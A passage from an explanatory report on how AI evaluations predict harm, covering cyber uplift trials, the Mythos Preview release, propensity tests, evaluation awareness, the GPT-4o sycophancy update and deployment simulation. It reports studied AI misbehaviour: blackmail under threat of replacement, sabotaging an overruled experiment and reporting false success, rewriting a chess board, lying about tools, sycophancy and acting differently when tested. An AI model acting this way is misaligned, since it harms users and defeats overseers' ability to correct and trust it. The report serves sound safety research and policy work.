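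Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found weaknesses in the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a rough 95 percent interval, ignoring the matching, of 20 to 70 points. The agent working alone scored 76 but never got into the internal network, so its score was a poor guide to how deep an attack could go with a person involved.

AI also changed how people behaved, which a measure of skill alone would not have captured. Fifteen people with AI acted on systems outside the permitted scope, compared with two without it.

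Yu and colleagues probably found a larger effect than RAND because their participants had an agent instead of a chatbot, and because the researchers measured partial progress and chose a model that seldom refused this kind of work. The trials can't show how much each difference contributed.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, who would use it to secure software. Anthropic's tests had shown that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company feared that general access would speed up attacks. The thresholds in its own framework did not require the restriction, so the company was relying on its judgement.

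Independent tests supported the claim about capability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, a job that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts, a result compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. The network had no active defenders, so AISI drew no conclusion about well-defended systems.

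Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found a clear jump in exploiting known flaws, one of two abilities it considered separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploitation, into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months.

The other ability is finding flaws, where the practical gain was unclear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview, though their software had already been heavily audited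 and scanned by other AI tools. Mozilla, by contrast, rated the model on par with elite security researchers.

A fair comparison would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget on the same code. Without one, it is uncertain how much of the increase in recorded flaws was due to the model and how much to the programme being well funded. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves people time.

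It is even harder to tell whether the tests predicted attacks. Anthropic's warning was about general access, which the restriction prevented. If no wave of attacks followed, the restriction may have worked or the warning may have been exaggerated. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, without a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and others used benchmarks on which scores were already close to the maximum.

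In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. This release doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic added classifiers that pass risky cyber requests to a weaker model.

Records of misuse provide suggestive evidence at best. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity, choosing cases with enough detail to assess. It reported that the share it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year studied to 56 percent in the second. The ratings reflect how much AI helped with attacks, not how much damage victims suffered.

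The capability result seems to have predicted that Mythos Preview would be better at exploitation in realistic settings, but it is unknown whether it predicted additional harm.

### Sources of error

A model can look safer than it is if a test doesn't draw out its full ability. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so the novices must have left some of the models' ability unused. A trial with unskilled users therefore underestimates what a skilled attacker could do with a model, while the model's solo score overestimates what a typical novice could do with it. A regulator needs both results and some idea of who the attackers are.

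Testers also run out of time and money. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and AISI expected them to improve further with a higher limit. Anthropic reported that, late in its own evaluation, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

Even a thorough test becomes outdated, because users can make a model more capable after its release. They can add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and organises its work, or pay for more computing power on each task. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. A developer that tests only at release may therefore underestimate what its model can later do, so any regulatory duty to test should probably include retesting.

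Tests can also become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the hacking challenges that Anthropic used from a public benchmark, in all ten attempts. If every good model gets full marks on a test, developers can't use it to tell which is more dangerous, or by how much, and have to rely more on human judges. In an outside review of the CB-2 decision for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Anthropic had already described its CB-2 decision for the earlier Mythos 5 as much less clear than those for previous models.

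Finally, a model might perform below its ability when tested, for example because it detects the test. A failure is therefore evidence that the risk is limited only if the model performed as well as it could. Giving the model more tools and better prompts wouldn't necessarily prevent underperformance. Models can also exploit loopholes in a test, which makes them look more capable than they are.

### Rating the evidence

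Capability tests are most valid when a model fails a task that attackers can't avoid, and less valid when it succeeds. Written questions are now a poor guide to laboratory work. Uplift trials are more valid for both predicting harm and attributing it because they measure the difference AI makes, but the present estimates are too imprecise for a court. If AI help never prevents a success, the estimate that novices are 1.42 times as likely to succeed with AI implies a 30 percent chance that a novice who succeeded with it would have failed without it. The interval around that estimate runs from no effect to a 62 percent chance, so it includes values on both sides of the civil standard of proof, which is more likely than not.

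Nobody knows the error rate of threshold decisions, because nobody has compared a series of them with what happened later. The regulator in the earlier economic example had a test that was right 90 percent of the time, but no developer has the evidence to claim a similar figure. Individual trials do allow some estimate of how often they would miss a real effect. Given how few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

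Outsiders can get some of this evidence. AISI and others tested Mythos Preview before most people could use it, and anyone with funding can run a trial with public models. But only the developer can supply a version without safeguards, and outsiders with early access may be testing a weaker version than the one customers get.

Coverage is narrow, because the best trials concern only novices in biology and people with varying skills in cybersecurity.

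## Tests of how a model tends to behave

The case of the man and the chatbot requires a propensity evaluation rather than a capability test. Evaluators write a scenario that gives the model an opportunity to misbehave, usually by including a temptation or a vulnerable user. They run the scenario many times because a model's replies vary. A grader, usually another language model with written instructions, decides whether each run contains the misbehaviour, and the evaluators report the share of runs that do.

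*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), for example, tests models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. The score is the share of correct answers that the model abandons.

Tests of more serious misbehaviour need an invented scenario. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an AI agent a task and two tools for completing it, one permitted and one clearly forbidden. The permitted tool always returns an error, and messages put the agent under growing pressure to finish.

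### Blackmail, sabotage and cheating

The best-known design comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which tested 16 models in 2025. Each model played "Alex", an agent that reads and sends email at a fictional company. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace Alex that day. In the main version, Alex also has a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicts with the company's new direction. In a second scenario, a supposed competitor asks Alex for confidential defence blueprints.

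Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Blackmail: conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
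| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When there was neither a threat nor a conflicting goal, no model blackmailed anyone, and there was only one leak, by Llama 4 Maverick.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and different stories. In one, the model is a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment on AI welfare grounds, and the project lead has overruled it. GPT-5.5 graded 20 runs for each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the data that the experiment depended on with zeros and then reported success. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, though many of them interfered openly.

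Other tests check for reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task as intended. In one, models had to beat a strong chess program. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games, and DeepSeek R1 in 8 percent.

### From the scenario to the world

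Each of these rates applies only to its own scenario. The regulator wants an average over everything that happens in use:

p = Σ f(s) × r(s)

Here f(s) is the share of real conversations that resemble situation s, and r(s) is the rate of misbehaviour in that situation. A propensity evaluation estimates r for a few situations and leaves f unknown. Suppose Claude Opus 4 would blackmail someone in 96 percent of situations like Alex's. Such situations would produce about one case of blackmail per billion email sessions if they occur in one session in a billion, and about a thousand if they occur in one in a million.

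Evaluators also tend to choose situations where r is high. Anthropic repeatedly rewrote its prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and closed off harmless options, for example by making the chief executive unreachable. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from AISI, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their tests and had to modify them to get some.

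Summerfield and colleagues, also at AISI, argue that such results are weak evidence of how common the behaviour would be in the real world, because nobody knows whether it would occur in a less contrived story. They also suspect that the story makes ordinary confusion look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver between them without anyone calling it scheming.

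The rates also depend on details of the test. GPT-4.1 looks dangerous in two columns of the table and harmless in the third. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate from zero to 12 percent. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its rate from 96 to 37 percent. When Anthropic gave the same model eight different goals in the leak scenario, its rate ranged from 2 to 84 percent.

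Järviniemi and colleagues measured this sensitivity. They randomly varied 12 features of 11 scenarios, such as whether the AI faced a threat and whether its instructions discouraged misconduct, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. They then estimated how much each feature multiplied the odds of misbehaviour (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). Doubling the odds raises a misbehaviour rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, and a rate of 33 percent to 50 percent.

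Goals, conflicts over goals and direct instructions about conduct had the largest effects on misbehaviour. When giving the model a goal or a conflict made a large difference, it increased misbehaviour in 92 percent of cases. Threats had less consistent effects. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that these models misbehave because they calculate the consequences.

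Järviniemi and colleagues also guarded against circular analysis by testing their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. Suppose researchers adjust a threatening scenario until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat never mattered, because the researchers picked a version in which the model happened to misbehave.

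Anthropic's comparison with its control versions is open to this objection, but selection alone can hardly explain why so many models went from high rates to almost zero when Anthropic had tuned the prompts on only two of them. The direction of the effect is believable, but neither study provides a rate for ordinary use, so we can't calculate the resulting rate even if we know the effect doubles it.

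### The missing user

For the man in the example, the relevant situation includes who he is. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much that matters. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money modelled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile.

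For highly vulnerable users, scores for the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users of medium vulnerability, scores fell by about a point for answers about health and hardly changed for answers about money. For users of low vulnerability, the generic score was about right or slightly too low.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether users could avoid the problem by explaining their circumstances, adding one, three or five facts about the user to each question. They chose the facts by asking professionals which mattered most and, separately, asking ordinary users which they would disclose. The two lists were nearly the same. With five facts, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic score.

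The sizes of these gaps are uncertain, because the study had only three profiles for each level and theme, and nobody checked the grader against human experts. The gaps ran in the same direction for all three models and both subjects. The study used single questions, whereas the man's chatbot had weeks of his messages. This context might make its replies safer, but a test made of short questions with no information about the user would measure something quite different from his risk.

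### Errors in grading

Many of these results depend on how a language model reads a transcript. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) used a model for two steps of its measurements and compared both with coding by hand. Only one step passed the check. Lynch and colleagues note that their error bars cover only the sampling error from drawing 20 runs, not mistakes by the grader. Sampling error alone is large with so few runs. Finding 11 hidden interventions in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 34 to 74 percent, and finding none is compatible with a rate as high as 16 percent.

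Grading gets harder as the behaviour gets rarer. Suppose 1 reply in 100,000 encourages self-harm and the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000. Among a million replies, it would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and at most ten harmful ones. People could read the flagged replies and remove the false alarms, but they would not find any harmful replies the grader had missed.

A grader can also apply a bad definition correctly. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the chess study counted some unexpected moves as hacks, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have been playing badly. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, recent Claude models counted as misbehaving because they hadn't sent an email as instructed. The transcripts showed they had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which may be what a good assistant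 should do.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in May 2025. They showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher "test" score to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best of nine models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks.

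Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and chose the most revealing questions for each model. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These results may partly reflect writing style, because the identity of the model that wrote a real-world transcript explained 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed, when it should have explained none.

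Summerfield and colleagues object that a model can sort transcripts without knowing that it is being tested, just as a program can tell indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing where its own computer is. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice without being asked.

Developers look for unprompted awareness of being tested in a model's written reasoning and internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, internal signals suggested the model was considering whether it was being tested. Those signals were clear in 6.8 percent of individual conversation turns, but the model mentioned a test in only 1.1 percent, so reading only what it wrote would have missed most of this awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic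 reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In one version of the blackmail test, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the cases where its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5 percent of those where its output described it as a test. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears that tests understate the danger, because the runs were grouped by the model's own verdict, and the same reasoning could have produced both the verdict and the behaviour.

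Researchers can insert or delete thoughts about testing in a model's reasoning to see whether its behavior changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews two such experiments. Schoen and colleagues found that these edits changed how often models acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found small effects at most in models with published weights. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, which are similar rates. So a regulator can't correct the measured rate of such behavior by a standard factor.

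In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The company explained that the model had often said it was being tested and had probably noticed even when it didn't say so (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model for a similar reason. Developers have since begun comparing awareness in tests with awareness in real traffic.

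### The GPT-4o update

The clearest failure of prediction so far involved an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The company's review process had several parts:

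- automated tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality
- safety tests, mostly about malicious users but also about high-stakes questions such as suicide
- a trial in which a small number of users got the new version
- conversations between the model and experienced staff

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process didn't include a test for it. The company had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable test and trial results, and it decided to launch the new version.

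By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It initially said that several changes had each looked beneficial but together had made the model sycophantic. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users had much the same weakness because it relied on their approval, which sycophantic answers can win.

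This failure did not require a model that could recognise tests. The trial used real conversations, which should have avoided the problem of contrived scenarios, but OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing. A sycophancy test might have caught the fault, although such a test looks for a model giving up a correct answer under pressure, which is not quite the same as endorsing a reckless plan. The testers' vague remarks were the best evidence available.

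OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to give testers' impressions more weight. The episode left a public record of what the company knew and when, which could matter to a court deciding whether a later injury was foreseeable.

### What a release decision can use

Stress tests can be useful even when their scenarios are unrealistic, because their purpose is to discover possible failures early enough to prevent them. Anthropic said that it knew of no real case of the behaviour it had found and that its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur. Lynch and colleagues present their frequencies as rough estimates and warn against ranking models by them, because a low rate may only mean that the researchers didn't find the version of the scenario that would trigger the behaviour in that model.

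If a model blackmails someone in even one reasonably coherent scenario, its safety training doesn't reliably prevent blackmail. These researchers mostly made no claim about how often such scenarios occur, so critics who object that the scenario is rare are mostly not disputing what the researchers said.

The same reply weakens a developer's case when the results are good. If a model fails a capability test after evaluators have tried hard to make it succeed, the failure is reassuring. A propensity test is informative when it finds misbehaviour but much less so when it finds none, because the evaluators may have tried the wrong scenario or the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

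Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests. The models may really have improved, but another study reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* suggests that models that learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely when tested, even if they never mention the test. Success on a published scenario is therefore weaker evidence of safe behavior than success on one the model has never encountered.

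A developer can still use these tests to decide what to fix before release, or how much freedom to give a model. Anthropic concluded from its blackmail study that companies should be cautious about giving models sensitive information with little human oversight. That precaution makes sense whether the true rate of blackmail is one in a thousand or one in a million.

Comparing a new version with the old one on the same scenarios is also useful, because many of the test's flaws affect both. Anthropic reasons partly in this way in its system card for Claude Opus 5. It had rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Fable 5, as very low, and it reports no new concerning properties in Opus 5. The comparison is unreliable if the new version is better at recognising tests, so developers should report test awareness for both.

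These tests can't establish a credible upper limit on harm to inform a release decision. If a model behaves well in all of 100 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour in that scenario could still be about 3 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs. Developers could run that many, but the runs would also have to resemble real conversations, and the grader would have to catch every failure.

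A legal limit on the reported rate would be a mistake, since a developer could meet it by choosing a milder scenario. A regulator would learn more by requiring the developer to disclose how it found its scenarios, how many versions it tried, how often its grader was wrong and how often the model identified the scenario as a possible test.

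## Forecasts of misbehaviour checked after release

A developer with millions of users can test a new model on what they asked the last one, rather than guess what they will ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They gave new models the openings of real conversations with older ones, measured how often the new models misbehaved in their replies, and compared these forecasts with behaviour after release.

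Unlike a set of invented scenarios, a random sample of past conversations contains situations in roughly the same proportions as real use, so nobody has to estimate how common each one is.

### How deployment simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
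3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list, fix the instructions for the grader, and measure how often each misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. For someone like the man in the example, the opening could include a long history of his messages, which short scripted tests leave out. But the old model would have written all the earlier replies, so the simulation would miss any harm the new model would cause gradually over several replies.

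The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People in distress may be more likely than others to use temporary chats, so the sample may underrepresent them.

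GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment and unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are ways of misleading the user, such as inventing tool results. The list omits sycophancy, the fault in the GPT-4o update, but includes two similar categories, reinforcing delusional beliefs and encouraging emotional dependence.

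Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, meaning that they recorded them before looking at the results:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stayed where it had been for GPT-5.2.
- They would be more accurate than forecasts based on "challenging prompts", an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.
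- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

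### What the forecasts got right

The challenging prompts cover nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of those 13 (92 percent), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54 percent).

In five cases the simulation was right and the challenging prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Three of the five concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts on that subject, so those prompts could not be used to predict a direction. When the real change was smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the challenging prompts in 9, both little better than chance. Only four of the 13 large changes involve GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts. The simulation was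 right about all four, and the challenging prompts about two.

The simulation also forecast the rates themselves. Across all 20 categories and three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

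The correlation is weaker evidence for the simulation than it looks, because some of these misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

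The differences are in the individual categories. These are seven of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
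| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed a lot. It forecast the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. This was true of only three of the nine categories that changed less.

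### What they got wrong

A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so a fair test includes all 20 categories. The preregistered test compared how probable the observed counts were under each set of forecasts. On average, the simulation did slightly worse than GPT-5.2's old rates (p = 0.66), so the study did not support its main hypothesis.

That result depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation would have come out ahead if fabricated facts were excluded, but it would have lost by more than twice as much without its success in forecasting lies about tools.

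The simulation beat the challenging prompts, with better forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues had corrected errors in their data after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count this as confirmation. The simulation forecasts they registered before the release were not significantly better than the old rates (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). They report every version, including one correction, to GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, that made their own method look worse.

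The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional errors of this size make it hard to know whether a predicted jump is real.

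Calculator hacking harms few people, but some forecasts were also wrong in categories close to the man's case. The forecast for encouraging emotional dependence was three times too low. For unsafe help with self-harm, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was about 50 percent too high. The retrospective forecast for GPT-5.2 in the same category was 1.3 per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 5.0. A regulator relying on the GPT-5.2 forecast would have expected 130 unsafe replies about self-harm in ten million replies, instead of 500. Even a perfect forecast would not measure how many of those replies led to an injury.

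The hypothesis about new misbehaviour held up, since the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. That conclusion assumes that the audit detects any new misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. The only evidence for this assumption is calculator hacking, the one new misalignment that OpenAI identified in the period. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues showed that an audit of simulated conversations would have exposed it before the release. Detecting one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence about how many rarer ones an audit would miss.

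### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated setting differs from the real product or because users write different things to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on openings from its own real conversations. Any difference between the simulated and real rates then had to come mainly from the setting. They measured the effect of the change in what users wrote by comparing these simulated rates with GPT-5.4's simulated rates on openings from GPT-5.2's conversations.

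The setting's lack of realism caused most of the largest errors. In a perfectly realistic setting, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

Tools are harder to reproduce because search results change, and an unreleased coding agent with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of other tool calls and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared real and simulated sessions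 and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, compared with 11.6 percent when the simulator had none of this help.

The finding that changes in users' messages mattered less is reassuring only for modest updates. People will use a model with new abilities in ways that don't appear in old conversations, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after such a change. Misbehaviour rates also varied while a single model was in use. For the typical category, they varied more within that period than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models. A developer should probably sample the most recent conversations it has.

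Deployment simulation seems to avoid most evaluation awareness, which could make a model behave better in the test than in use. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 percent of simulated ones. Many of the real conversations it misjudged seem to have involved users informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments.

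The model's written reasoning showed the same pattern. In 0.12 percent of real conversations, the model discussed how someone might grade or monitor it, compared with 62 to 76 percent of runs in two groups of alignment tests. On every measure, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations in this comparison. A new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the replies, and it might notice that they are not its own. This is worth checking because Li and colleagues found that a model's writing style can affect how test-like a transcript seems.

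### Use before later releases and by outsiders

OpenAI has since used the method before releasing models. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056 percent of the model's replies would violate the company's harassment policy if no other safeguards operated. It also warns that the method is experimental and that its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the card reports that Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. The graders that checked for misalignment in the original study read the model's written reasoning. If the newer graders rely on it too, some of the drop could be due to less revealing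 reasoning rather than better behaviour.

Outside researchers can't normally obtain recent ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 in which people used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. In 63.9 percent of comparisons between two models, they correctly predicted which would misbehave more, only modestly better than chance.

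Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, an increase that could be due to chance.

An outsider with access to the model before release could use public conversations to make a rough forecast of how often it will misbehave. Checking the forecast afterwards would require the real rates, which only the developer can measure.

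### Failures too rare to sample

Simulation can only find a failure that occurs in the sample. Suppose that a failure has probability p in each conversation, and a developer tests n independent conversations. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a model fails each test independently with a small probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is about e^(-np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. A developer that sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3/n.

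After a million conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million, which allows up to 300 failures in 100 million conversations.

If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 10 million conversations, a test of one million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of finding no failures. The developer should still expect ten failures in 100 million conversations, which isn't an extreme amount of use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day.

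OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The catastrophes covered by the California and New York laws would presumably begin in much rarer conversations, so deployment simulation is better suited to harms like the man's. Williams and colleagues accept that developers still need adversarial tests for rare disasters.

### Extrapolating from near misses

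A language model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that usually produces a harmless reply might produce a harmful one in 1 of 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt can have some probability of causing a failure even if every reply in the test was harmless, and the elicitation probability shows how large it is.

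Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it often follows

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

They estimate the constants c and k from the ten highest-scoring prompts in a test and then calculate Q(n) for a much larger n.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the prompts are ten times as rare. If it keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold step, the worst of 10,000 prompts should have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance.

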